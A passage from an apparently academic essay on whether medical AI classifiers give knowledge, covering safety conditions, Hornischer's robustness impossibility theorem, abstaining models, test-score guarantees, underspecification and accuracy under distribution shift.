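Vandenburgh proposes replacing closeness with a condition on causes. A possible error in the causal chain from the fact to the evidence then matters only if it is likely or has actually occurred. The isotope did not decay, and clocks hardly ever fail in that way, so the person knows the time. This condition suits a hospital better than the original one because staff can estimate how often portable scanners blur an image, but have no obvious way to measure how close a possible world is.

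### Whether acting requires knowing

The premise that we should act only on what we know is harder to accept in medicine than in court. Suppose that leaving a patient's pneumonia untreated does 20 times as much harm as giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. If p is the probability of pneumonia, treatment does less expected harm whenever 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 5%. A doctor who believes there is a 30% chance of pneumonia should therefore treat the patient at once, even though the doctor doesn't know that the patient has it.

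A defender of the premise can reply that the doctor is acting on something else the doctor knows, which is that the chance is about 30%. This reply is reasonable, but it undermines Vandenburgh's conclusion. If knowing the odds is enough, the hospital needs to know how often the model is right in cases like this one, but not that this particular output is correct.

The argument works better against the narrower practice of treating a model's answer as settled. A doctor who treats on a 30% chance will keep looking for other explanations, while one who considers the matter settled may cancel the remaining tests. Vandenburgh has the second doctor in mind, and it is plausible that people should close an inquiry only when they know the answer. But a doctor can rely on a system while remaining unsure. The Blue Bus case also supports the argument less once we separate relying on an answer from closing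 the inquiry. An insurer could use the 80% figure to set the company's premiums, and nobody would accuse it of acting without knowledge. Perhaps the lawsuit troubles us because a court would be blaming someone.

Reliabilists can reply that Vandenburgh's cases already count against a system if one measures reliability over the right range. Around the fake barns, the belief "that's a barn" is usually false, so a reliabilist can criticise it for its low local success rate without mentioning knowledge. On this view, a model's odd tendencies are a problem only insofar as they cause errors in practice.

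The two sides still disagree about cases in which the local success rate is very high but knowledge is still missing. The usual example is a lottery. Before the draw, your belief that your ticket will lose is almost certainly right, but many philosophers deny that you know it, because winning is a nearby possibility. By the same reasoning, users of a diagnostic test that is wrong at random once in a million uses would never know that a patient was healthy, but I doubt that any hospital would reject the test for that reason.

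Grote and colleagues raise a related doubt about whether conditions like safety are compatible with good statistical practice. Statisticians routinely use methods that they expect to be wrong in a small, known share of cases. A condition that forbids error in any nearby possible situation would seem to rule out those methods as sources of knowledge.

### Pixels and situations

Whichever account the hospital prefers, it needs a way to tell which situations are similar to the actual one. Images allow a shortcut because a computer stores them as grids of numbers. One can define the distance between two images as the average difference between their pixels and count every image within a small distance ε as nearby.

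Vandenburgh gives two reasons why this doesn't work. If a patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, the situation would have been almost the same, but nearly every pixel might have changed. A row of six pixels that crosses some ribs might have the values 0, 100, 0, 100, 0, 100. If the image shifts by one pixel, the row becomes 100, 0, 100, 0, 100, 0. Every pixel has changed by 100, so the average difference is 100, the largest possible. If instead the patient stays still and a speck of dust turns one dark pixel bright, the average difference is only about 17.

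The second reason is that very different situations can produce the same image. Suppose a patient has Covid-19 and the scanner produces a certain X-ray. In another possible situation, the patient is healthy, but a hacker has replaced the patient's real X-ray in the hospital's records with an exact copy of that image. The distance between the two images is zero, but many facts would have to change to get from the first situation to the second.

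A proof that a model's answer stays the same for every image within a small pixel distance might not cover a patient who shifts slightly, and it can't reveal a forgery. A better measure would be based on events in the hospital, such as a patient moving or a nurse fetching the other scanner, and how each event changes the image. Vandenburgh thinks such a formal measure would be worth developing but doesn't offer one. Vandenburgh suggests judging any candidate by whether it agrees with philosophers' verdicts about particular cases.

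### One model in two hospitals

How close a possible error is can also depend on which other patients a hospital has. Vandenburgh imagines a model that detects Covid-19 but mistakes SARS, a disease caused by a related virus, for Covid. Suppose, for illustration, that the model flags 95 of every 100 Covid patients, every SARS patient, and nobody else. Each hospital below has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have Covid.

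| SARS patients | Patients flagged | Share of flags that are false | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | 1% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 105 | 10% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 145 | 34% | 94.5% |

In the hospital with 50 SARS patients, about a third of the flags are false, although overall accuracy is still 94.5%. Vandenburgh would say that every Covid diagnosis there is unsafe, including the 95 correct ones, because each of those patients could easily have been a SARS patient. In the hospital with one SARS patient, the same model gives safe diagnoses.

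"Could easily have been a SARS patient" is ambiguous. It might mean that this person could easily have caught SARS, which may be false of someone who has never been near it. The argument works better if it means that a different person, who had SARS, could easily have been in the scanner. But then an error about one patient counts against a belief about another. Williamson's and Pritchard's versions of safety allow for that, but Sosa's doesn't, because it covers only the belief actually held. Zhao argues in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* that no existing proposal about which other beliefs to include gives the right verdict in every case.

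Vandenburgh suggests counting an error as nearby if its probability, given that the model has flagged the patient, is above some threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the diagnoses are safe in a hospital with five SARS patients and unsafe in one with six. The sixth patient's arrival would therefore make 95 correct diagnoses unsafe. Any sharp threshold will have this effect, and a hospital can avoid it by using the percentages instead of a threshold.

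Williamson would not accept any threshold. He points out that if someone has been shot, they were not safe from being shot, however small the risk was. On his view, even one SARS patient might be enough to make the diagnoses unsafe. Small risks also add up. If each flag has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that 100 flags are all right is about 37%. With a threshold, a doctor might know of each of the 100 patients that they have Covid, even though at least one probably doesn't. Vandenburgh accepts a similar result, that a party host can safely believe all 50 guests will come even though each has a 10% chance of not turning up.

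The example is also a problem for Buijsman's local range. The X-rays of a given patient and of similar patients look the same in both hospitals, so a range based only on similarity between inputs would lead to the same verdict in both. Telling the hospitals apart requires considering how often each one sees each kind of patient.

The hospital might still be able to use the model. Its negative answers are equally reliable in both places, since only about 0.6% of them are wrong however many SARS patients there are. If doctors are deciding whether to isolate a flagged patient, the confusion hardly matters, because the patient always has one of the two diseases and doctors would isolate for either. It would matter if they were deciding whether to give a drug that works only against Covid. Which errors count therefore depends partly on what the staff intend to do with the answer.

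Vandenburgh's threshold uses the actual frequency of SARS, whether or not the doctor knows it. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* defends a stricter condition, Safety*, under which a belief is knowledge only if it couldn't easily be false relative to the doctor's own perspective. On this condition, a doctor who can't check an opaque system's outputs, and can't rule out that it is malfunctioning, would lack knowledge in high-stakes cases even with good evidence that the system is reliable. Safety* has the merit of accounting for the doctor's ignorance, but it also means that a doctor in the hospital with one SARS patient might fail to know things that are almost certain to be true.

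### Whether possible attacks count

Adversarial inputs make the choice of possibilities especially contentious, because many models can nearly always be fooled by some altered input. Vandenburgh cites a method that can change a classifier's answer by altering a single pixel. If every such input counted as nearby, hardly any of these models' answers would be safe.

Vandenburgh thinks that attacks count only where they are likely enough. People can be deceived too. A zoo could paint mules to look like zebras and fool most visitors, but we don't conclude that visitors to ordinary zoos never know what they are looking at. By the same reasoning, a hospital where nobody is tampering with images can ignore altered X-rays, and a hospital that is worried about tampering can restrict access to its image files without changing the model.

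Others regard resistance to such inputs as essential everywhere. One reason is that an attack can reveal an existing defect. If a picture plainly shows a horse and a model labels it a dog, the model may have been using the wrong features on ordinary pictures too. The demand also fits the more general principle that every trustworthy behaviour is robust. *Robustness and Trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) lists this principle among four that seem desirable at first sight.

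Vandenburgh's argument is stronger for a decision about one hospital. Requiring a model to withstand every possible deception would set a standard that radiologists also fail, since a good enough forgery would fool them. A strange answer to an altered image is a reason to test the model further on ordinary images. If it does well on those, the strange answer alone doesn't show that the model is likely to mislead its users.

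But the likelihood of an attack depends on what an attacker stands to gain, and relying on a model can increase that gain. If an insurer started paying claims based on the pneumonia model's answers, some people would acquire a motive to alter scans. The absence of attacks during a trial, when nothing depended on the output, would then be poor evidence about what would happen afterwards. Vandenburgh allows that stronger protection may be necessary where nobody can secure the inputs and capable attackers have a motive, as with systems that look for automated accounts on social media. The hospital would have to find out who could alter an image before it reaches the pneumonia model, and what they would gain.

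## Why robustness cannot be demanded of every output

Once the hospital decides which situations are nearby, it might require that the pneumonia model never give an answer that would change in any of them. Hornischer proves that this requirement is too strict for almost any useful model. A model that reports pneumonia for some images and not for others must switch between the two answers somewhere. Close to the switch, a slight change in the image changes the answer, however good the model is.

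Hornischer's main example is a model that reads handwritten digits. A behaviour, written φ, is anything the model does with an image that an outside observer can describe, such as classifying it as a 7. The model shows φ robustly on an image, written Rφ, if it also shows φ on every relevantly similar image. To rely on the model's 7s in general, people want every one of them to be robust, including those on images new to the model. In symbols, φ → Rφ ("if φ, then Rφ") should be true of every realistic image, as opposed to meaningless static.

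### A chain of small steps

We can illustrate the problem by replacing images with the numbers from 0 to 1, where 0 stands for a clear 2, 1 stands for a clear 7, and the numbers in between stand for shapes that gradually turn from one into the other. Suppose the model answers "7" for every number above 0.5 and "2" for the rest, and that two inputs count as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. The answer at 0.9 is robust because every similar input also gets a 7, but the answer at 0.55 isn't, because 0.46 is similar and gets a 2. The same problem affects every input between 0.4 and 0.6, so none of the answers in that range are robust.

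Moving the boundary doesn't help. Suppose the designers require every output of 7 to be robust, and the model outputs 7 at 1. It must then also output 7 at 0.91, because that input is similar. That output must be robust too, so the model must output 7 at 0.82, and so on. After twelve steps the chain reaches 0, where the model must output 7 for a clear 2. The designers can avoid this only if the model never outputs 7.

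A smaller distance makes the chain longer without changing where it ends, but it reduces the share of inputs affected. If every input is equally likely, 20% of them lack a robust answer at a distance of 0.1, compared with 2% at 0.01. A buyer would want to know this share, and the impossibility result gives no information about it.

Hornischer's first theorem extends the argument to real images, on the assumption that realistic images form a path-connected set, meaning that one could gradually turn any realistic image into any other while passing only through realistic images. If we cut such a path into steps shorter than the chosen distance, the same reasoning applies, so a behaviour can be robust wherever it occurs only if the model shows it on every image or on none. The theorem holds for any measure of similarity, not just pixel distance, on which a chain of similar inputs links every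 two inputs. The measure Vandenburgh hopes for, based on events such as a patient moving, would therefore avoid the problem only if it left some inputs with no such chain between them.

Williamson used a chain like this to argue that we do not always know our own mental states. In his example, someone feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. Suppose that whenever they feel cold, they are in a position to know it. By the safety condition, someone who knows they feel cold could not easily be wrong about it, so they must still feel cold a millisecond later. Repeating this step from dawn onward implies that they feel cold at noon, which is false. So at some moment they feel cold without being in a position to know it. Similarly, at some point on the line the model answers 7, but not robustly.

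### Four principles

Hornischer's main theorem does not assume the fixed distance or the connected set of inputs that the chain argument depends on. It leaves "robustly" and "trustworthy" undefined and shows what follows if they satisfy four principles.

The first is Factivity. If a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour:

Rφ → φ

If the model outputs 7 on every image similar to this one, then it outputs 7 on this one, because an image is similar to itself.

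The Robustness principle applies only to trustworthy behaviours, and says that the model shows them robustly whenever it shows them:

φ → Rφ

If people are to trust the model's 7s, a faint smudge should not turn one of them into a 1.

Countermodels requires a clear negative case. If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some image, there must be an image, possibly a very different one, on which it is robustly absent. With ¬ for "not" and E for "on some image", this is

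¬φ → E R¬φ

If a model doesn't answer 7 for every image, there should be at least one image that no slight change would make it label as a 7, such as a neat 2 or a completely black square.

Moore-closure is harder to grasp. If φ is trustworthy, then so is the behaviour

φ ∨ R¬φ

where ∨ means "or". Call an image a near-7 if the model does not answer 7 on it but does answer 7 on some similar image. The formula then amounts to "this image is not a near-7". Hornischer's reasoning is that we should trust a model's 7s only if we can also trust that slight changes won't trick it into giving them. The name refers to sentences of the form "p, but I do not know it", associated with the philosopher G. E. Moore, which can be true although nobody could ever know them.

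Hornischer proves that if all four principles hold, every trustworthy behaviour is trivial in the sense that a model that shows it on one image similar to a given image shows it on all such images. A trustworthy behaviour would therefore have no boundary anywhere. Because the "inputs" can include the model's internal weights, the result also applies to the demand that a model would have behaved the same way if its developers had presented the training data in a different order.

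### Fitch's lemma

The proof adapts an argument about knowledge that Frederic Fitch published in 1963. Fitch credited it to an anonymous referee, who was identified much later as the logician Alonzo Church. The argument is usually used against the view that people could come to know any truth. Suppose there is a coin under the floor and nobody knows it. That whole statement is true, so on this view somebody could know it. But that person would know that there is a coin and also know that nobody knows there is, which is a contradiction. The view therefore implies that people already know every truth.

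*Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) notes that the argument works for knowledge and any other operator that is factive and distributes over "and". Knowledge distributes over "and" because someone who knows "p and q" knows p and knows q. "Robustly" does too, because a model that robustly shows two behaviours together robustly shows each of them.

Hornischer replaces "somebody knows" with "robustly" and "possibly" with "on some image". Suppose the model's 7s are trustworthy and at least one near-7 exists.

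1. By Moore-closure, "this image is not a near-7" is also a trustworthy behaviour, and it is absent on the near-7.
2. By Countermodels, there must be an image t on which it is robustly absent. Every image similar to t is then a near-7.
3. The model does not answer 7 on any near-7, so it does not answer 7 on any image similar to t.
4. By Factivity, t is itself a near-7, so the model answers 7 on some image similar to t. This contradicts step 3.

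If the model doesn't answer 7 on an image, it therefore doesn't answer 7 on any similar image, so there are no near-7s. The Robustness principle rules out the reverse case, in which the model answers 7 on an image but gives a different answer on a similar one.

Countermodels looks like the weakest of the four principles. It is hard to deny for "answers 7", because a black square is an obvious example. But the proof applies it to "is not a near-7", where it requires an image surrounded entirely by near-7s. There is little reason to expect such an image, since near-7s should lie along the edge of the 7s instead of filling a region of their own. Hornischer also leans towards giving up a principle rather than accepting triviality, and finds that Countermodels is the one that fails under the more promising definitions of robustness.

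Nobody appears to have published a reply to the paper yet. Hornischer suggests that existing responses to Fitch's paradox might carry over to robustness. Dorothy Edgington, for example, would replace the claim that people could know every truth with the claim that they could know, of every actual truth, that it is actually true. The truth can then hold in one situation while the knowledge of it exists in another. Other responses change the underlying logic. Hornischer leaves open whether any of these responses leads to a workable definition of robustness.

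### Fixed margins, shrinking margins and probabilities

Hornischer compares three definitions of "robustly". They lead to different results for the model with its boundary at 0.5.

| The answer is robust if the model gives it on | Inputs with no robust answer | Principle given up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| every input less than 0.1 away | between 0.4 and 0.6 | none, so only trivial behaviour qualifies |
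| every input within some distance, however small | 0.5 only | Countermodels |
| more than 2/3 of inputs drawn evenly from within 0.1 | about 0.467 to 0.533 | Countermodels, in Hornischer's example |

Defining similarity by a fixed distance, which Hornischer calls uniform robustness, satisfies all four principles and so allows only trivial behaviour. The Robustness principle alone is enough to rule out anything else, because similarity is then mutual. If a 2 lies within 0.1 of a 7, the 7 also lies within 0.1 of the 2, so the 7 is not robust. Hornischer considers this definition too strong for all but the simplest tasks.

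Non-uniform robustness lets the margin shrink as inputs approach the boundary. The 7 at 0.51 has a margin of 0.01, and the 7 at 0.5001 has a margin of 0.0001. Every 7 has some margin, so every 7 is robust. Countermodels fails because 0.5 is the only near-7, so no other near-7s surround it. People also don't need to choose a distance measure to apply the definition, because the standard measures of distance between images all agree on which answers have some margin.

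Ordinary neural networks pass this test automatically. Hornischer imagines a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a stop sign and answers "yes" when the estimate is above 0.9. Such networks are continuous, so if the estimate is 0.9001, any small enough change to the image will leave it above 0.9. Every "yes" is therefore robust regardless of the network's training, even if a small sticker on the sign would turn it into a "no". Requiring a minimum margin would exclude such cases, but it would bring back the fixed distance and its problems. Hornischer also considers replacing distance between pixels with a measure of similarity closer to human perception, which might not make every network robust.

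One could instead report the average margin, which is 0.25 in the number example if all inputs are equally likely. This is more informative than a definition every network satisfies, but the average can be large even when the images from one group of patients all lie close to the boundary.

Under the third definition, which uses probability, an answer is robust if the model would probably also give it on a nearby input chosen at random, with closer inputs more likely to be chosen. Hornischer uses an example with only two states, a and b, and a threshold of 2/3 to show that this definition can avoid triviality. The model shows a behaviour p in state a but not in state b.

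| Starting from | Chance of drawing a | Chance of drawing b | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, where the model shows p | 3/4 | 1/4 | p is robust |
| b, where it does not | 1/2 | 1/2 | neither p nor its absence is robust |

The Robustness principle holds for p, because p occurs only in a and is robust there. Moore-closure holds because the absence of p is never robust, which makes "p or robustly not p" equivalent to p. But Countermodels fails, because p is absent in b but not robustly absent anywhere.

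Probabilistic robustness can violate Factivity as well. If the model answers 7 on an image but 2 on 90% of the images sampled from around it, the model counts as robustly answering 2 on that image. The theorem still applies, because its proof needs only a weaker form of Factivity, which holds, for example, when the threshold is at least 1/2 and sampling around each state has a large enough chance of returning that same state. In the two-state example, a chance of 1/3 is enough.

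The two-state example shows that the escape is logically possible, but an ordinary classifier may not be able to use it. In the number example, only 55% of the inputs drawn from around 0.51 get a 7, so the 7 at 0.51 is not robust and the Robustness principle fails for 7s. The probability threshold narrows the zone without robust answers to a third of its width under the fixed distance, but does not eliminate it.

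Another drawback of the definition is that a combination of robust behaviours may not be robust. A model might show each of two behaviours on three quarters of nearby inputs, but both together on only half. With a threshold of 2/3, each behaviour would be robust but the combination would not. Hornischer connects this to the lottery paradox in philosophy and suggests adapting Hannes Leitgeb's theory of belief, which roughly requires that a high probability stay high as more relevant information arrives.

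Language models generate text partly at random, so a probabilistic definition of robustness suits them. Hornischer's example is the prompt "Tell me an interesting fact about Paris". The model's mention of Paris can be called robust if the probability that it mentions Paris again, given the same prompt, exceeds a threshold. This measures stability across repeated answers, so the effect of rewording the prompt would need a separate test.

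### The same proof applied to explanations

Because the theorem doesn't define "robustly", Hornischer can read Rφ as "we can explain why the model shows φ". Factivity then means that nobody can correctly explain a behaviour the model doesn't show. If we call a behaviour trustworthy when we can explain it whenever it occurs, the Robustness principle is true by definition. Hornischer argues that Moore-closure holds too, because anyone who can explain a behaviour can also explain why they can, by pointing to the explanation. Unless explainability is trivial, Countermodels must then fail, and Hornischer concludes that "the absence of some explainable behavior is inexplicable".

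The theorem gives no reason to think that any ordinary output, such as a missed pneumonia, cannot be explained. Its proof concerns an unusual case, in which the model does not answer 7 and we cannot explain why not. To explain both facts together, we would have to explain why the model did not answer 7, which by assumption we cannot do.

### Declining to answer

Engineers encountered the simple version of the problem earlier and responded by letting models abstain. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) add an output for declining to classify an input. They then require that two inputs within a set distance of each other never receive different classifications, unless the model abstains on one of them. In the number example, the model could abstain between 0.45 and 0.55, so that any input it classifies as a 2 would be at least 0.1 away from any input it classifies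 as a 7.

Abstaining doesn't refute Hornischer's theorem, because "answers 7" is still not robust. The model answers 7 at 0.56 and abstains at 0.5. The new requirement ensures that when the model answers 7, it robustly does not answer 2. In symbols, with φ for "answers 7" and ψ for "answers 2", the model satisfies φ → R¬ψ instead of φ → Rφ. The chain can now run from 7 to an abstention and then to 2 without breaking the requirement at any step. A hospital may well be satisfied with this, since an abstention can send the image to a radiologist, while a wrong answer might send the patient home.

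A model that always abstains meets the requirement, as Leino and colleagues point out, so a supplier should report how often its model abstains. A model can also abstain because an input is unfamiliar, even if the input is not near a boundary. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) studies a rule that gives an input the label of the closest training example if that example is close enough, and otherwise answers "don't know".

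Another approach uses the model's confidence. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) requires stable answers only on inputs where confidence is high, on the assumption that a good network has low confidence near its decision boundaries. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) looks for the lowest confidence level above which a network's answers are stable.

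*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 2024 requirement of stability around every confident answer can still be too strict. Suppose a network is 95% confident that an image shows a dog, but changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. The dog answer violates the requirement, even though users who reject every answer below 80% confidence will never act on the cat answer. The paper therefore requires two similar inputs to get the same answer only when the network is confident about both. Its method can prove this for networks with layers of 500 units, compared with 15 units for the earlier method. The paper's largest inputs have 561 values, whereas a chest X-ray has many thousands of pixels.

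Suppose the pneumonia model abstained on 100 of the hospital's 1,000 test images, and that these included 30 of its 50 errors. It would be right on 880 of the other 900, or about 98%, and a radiologist would have to read one image in ten. Abstention would miss the remaining 20 errors because the model was not close to a boundary when it made them. A model that has learned a shortcut, such as the space above a patient's shoulders, can be confidently and stably wrong. Abstention also requires someone to take over. If no radiologist is in the building during a night shift, one patient in ten might get no answer.

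### Gaps between realistic inputs

The model would not need to abstain near its boundary if no realistic input fell there. Suppose the only realistic inputs in the number example lie between 0 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 1. The model with its boundary at 0.5 then meets the original requirement, because no realistic 2 is within 0.1 of a realistic 7. Hornischer accepts this. Under a fixed distance, triviality means only that the model gives the same output throughout each cluster of inputs connected by small steps, which is harmless if every 7 is in one cluster and every 2 is in another.

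Handwritten digits may well be like this. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, suggest that one can gradually turn any 2 into any other 2 without leaving the 2s, but that turning a 2 into an 8 would probably involve images that are neither. They tested this with image generators that map random noise to pictures continuously, and so cannot reproduce a set of images with gaps in it. With the same computing budget, they trained one generator on all the images and, for comparison, a separate generator for each class. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, the separate generators scored 13.5 and the single one 19.1 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When they split the images at random instead of by digit, the score worsened to 23.7, so the improvement did not come merely from having more generators.

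This evidence is indirect, and the separate generators did worse on a collection with 100 classes, perhaps because each class had too few images. Still, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites the conclusion as evidence that images from different classes form disconnected sets.

A gap also has to be wide enough, because a chain of steps can jump over a narrow one. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the gaps between classes in four image collections. In MNIST, any two training images of different digits differ by at least 0.737 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, while experiments with adversarial inputs typically change no pixel by more than 0.1. In the other three collections, the gaps were also at least three times as large as the usual changes, once the researchers had removed a few duplicates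 and very noisy images. They also proved that when the classes themselves are this far apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of the usual size.

Yang and colleagues add that standard collections are "quite clean" and rarely contain pictures of dogs that look like cats. Their measurements cover only the images in those collections, not every image a system might receive. A hospital can't set aside duplicates and noisy images in the same way, because each one belongs to a patient.

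Connected inputs are also more plausible for pneumonia than for digits. Hardly anyone writes a shape halfway between a 2 and an 8, but a lung can go from clear to clouded over several days, and an X-ray taken at any point in between would be realistic. Any model or radiologist that labels the first image healthy and the last one pneumonia has to switch labels somewhere along the way.

An unstable answer does little harm if the illness itself is borderline, since doctors can repeat the scan the next day. But the model's boundary may not lie where the real borderline cases are. The hospital could show radiologists the images on which a slight change alters the model's answer, to see whether they are hard to diagnose. If the radiologists can diagnose most of them at a glance, the model's boundary is in the wrong place, and Hornischer's theorem does not justify that.

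## What a high test score leaves open

The pneumonia model can score 95% with its boundary in the wrong place, as long as few test images fall in the region it misclassifies. A high score still rules out some failures. Grote and colleagues mention that a deep neural network trained on random static fits its training examples very well and then fails on new ones. A held-out test, such as the hospital's 1,000 images, would reveal this failure because it uses only examples that played no part in building the model.

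### What the test guarantees

Suppose someone is about to draw N test images at random from a source. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance of a misleading score. Before the draw, the chance that the success rate will differ from the model's true accuracy on that source by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2Nε²).

With 1,000 images, the chance of being off by 5 points or more is at most about 1.3%. With only 100 portable images, the formula gives no useful limit on the chance of an error that large, and for errors of 15 points or more the chance is at most about 2%. So the hospital knows the 95% figure fairly precisely but the 68% figure only roughly.

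The guarantee holds only if the test is used once. Suppose a supplier builds 20 models whose true accuracy is 95%, tests them all on the same 1,000 images, and sells the one with the highest score. If the models' errors are independent, the winner will score about 96.3% on average, although it is no better than the rest. Grote and colleagues therefore insist that developers choose a model before they look at the test data. The drawback is that developers can't train on the images they set aside.

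The guarantee also doesn't extend to images from any other source. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, describe how theorists have tried to extend it, with limits of the form

|accuracy at home − accuracy elsewhere| ≤ d(home, elsewhere),

where d measures how far apart the two sources are. One such measure is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of cases. If the share of portable scans rises from 10% to 40% and nothing else changes, d is at most 0.30, so accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 100%. The hospital's own formula gives 86%, which is far more informative, but only because staff know what changed and tested both kinds of image. For a hospital in another country, nobody knows d, and if it is close to 1 the limit allows any accuracy at all.

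### Equal scores from different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed how much a test score can leave undecided. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they call a way of building models underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Which of these models it produces can then depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training.

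Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days people stay infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, β = 0.3 and D = 10 fit the data as well as β = 0.7 and D = 2. But with the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, about 5%. A health ministry could not use accuracy on the early data, however high, to choose between the two forecasts.

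D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common network, changing only the random starting point. The training data was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested all 50 copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on badly distorted versions, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

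| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The models' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a model's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on distorted ones. Despite their nearly identical scores on ordinary photographs, any two of the models disagreed on about 16% of those photographs and about 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

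The distortions were the most severe in the set, and a classifier that is right 20% of the time is too inaccurate to rely on. The models did much worse on brightened images and ObjectNet than on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy differed little from one model to another. The random starting point therefore mattered a lot for some changes and hardly at all for others.

In a medical example closer to the hospital's situation, D'Amour and colleagues built ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The models again differed only in their random starting values, this time at the last stage of training. The team tested them on 3,712 photographs from four types of camera used in training and 287 from a fifth type that was not. Performance varied more between models on the unfamiliar camera type, and the smaller sample would not easily explain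 the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models had confidence levels that were almost equally reliable on the four familiar types, but clearly differed in reliability on the fifth.

The Covid-19 model that relied on the space above patients' shoulders failed for a different reason. Its training data rewarded a shortcut, so retraining on the same data would probably produce the same defect. Underspecified training, by contrast, can produce a good model on one run and a bad one on the next, even when both get the same test score. If the supplier retrains the pneumonia model on the same images and it scores 95% again, the hospital's figure of 68% for portable scans may no longer apply.

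### Medical systems away from home

An external validation tests a model on data from an institution that had no part in building it. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) describes an early external validation with puzzling results. The model was trained on chest X-rays taken at the US National Institutes of Health in Maryland, and the researchers tested it on X-rays from Spain. They measured the chance that the model would rank a random image with a given condition above a random image without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

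The measure fell from 0.73 to 0.60 for infiltration, a loose term for cloudy areas in the lung, and from 0.81 to 0.74 for nodules, but it rose from 0.73 to 0.83 for pneumonia. A model's score elsewhere can therefore be lower or higher than its home score.

The labels may be part of the explanation. Cohen and colleagues noticed an online discussion disputing some of them. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that software extracted the Maryland labels from written reports, and that neither the reports nor the software is public. If doctors in the two countries use "infiltration" differently, the score can fall even though the model responds to the same patches of lung. The rise for pneumonia could come from more accurate labels or more obvious cases in Spain.

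A field study in Thailand found a failure that an accuracy figure would not show. During development, Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy did as well as certified eye specialists. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) observed eye screenings and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used it. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted as too poor in quality to grade. Many clinics couldn't darken a room properly, so their photographs were worse than those in the training data.

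The share of images that got an answer was the target that did not stay stable, though the system's accuracy on the images it accepted may have stayed high. A careful system should arguably reject bad photographs, but the clinics wanted quick answers for their patients and got none for about one image in five.

More recent medical results are similar, though the size of the effect varies. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested models that use scans to predict how long patients will survive, under altered scanning conditions such as different exposure times and slice thicknesses. The models generally ranked patients by survival less accurately, but the loss was modest for overall survival.

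### When accuracy at home predicts accuracy elsewhere

Miller and colleagues found strong evidence that, despite these cases, a home score still helps predict a model's accuracy when conditions change. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and tested each one on data from the same source as its training data and on data from elsewhere. The models that did better at home nearly always did better elsewhere too. When the researchers plotted the two accuracies against each other on a suitable scale, the points fell close to a straight line. For models that classified satellite photographs, accuracy on older images accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on images taken years later.

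The line usually lay below equality, so accuracy fell, but by a predictable amount. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why. Imagine each class of images as a cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions. A new source moves the clouds closer together by a factor α, widens them by a factor γ, and shifts them in a random direction. In so many dimensions, a random direction will hardly ever be one that matters to a given model, so approximately

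Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With the ratio of 0.7 that they used in a simulation, the results would be as follows.

| Accuracy at home | Accuracy elsewhere |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 72% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 88% |
| 98% | 92% |

A hospital choosing among these four models should buy the last one, wherever it plans to use the model. But the hospital can't calculate the second column from the first unless someone has already tested other models in the new place and found the ratio.

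The theory also suggests that the line should break when the shift is related to what the models learned, because it assumes that the two are unrelated. An attacker who knows the model can create such a shift by choosing the most damaging direction. It can also happen by accident, when the models depend on a shortcut feature that the new source lacks.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves, including a medical one. They trained models to spot tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from a new hospital that stained and photographed its slides differently. Models that were right 95% of the time on samples from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from the new one.

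The results on underspecification and those on the line conflict less than they seem to. D'Amour and colleagues compared models with the same home score, while Miller and colleagues compared models whose home scores ranged widely. A home score can separate a poor model from a good one but be no help in choosing between two that both score 95%. Buyers usually face the second choice, because suppliers don't offer their poor models. Both sets of results also depend on the kind of change, with little scatter for some kinds and a great deal for others.

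### Why the line may be misleading

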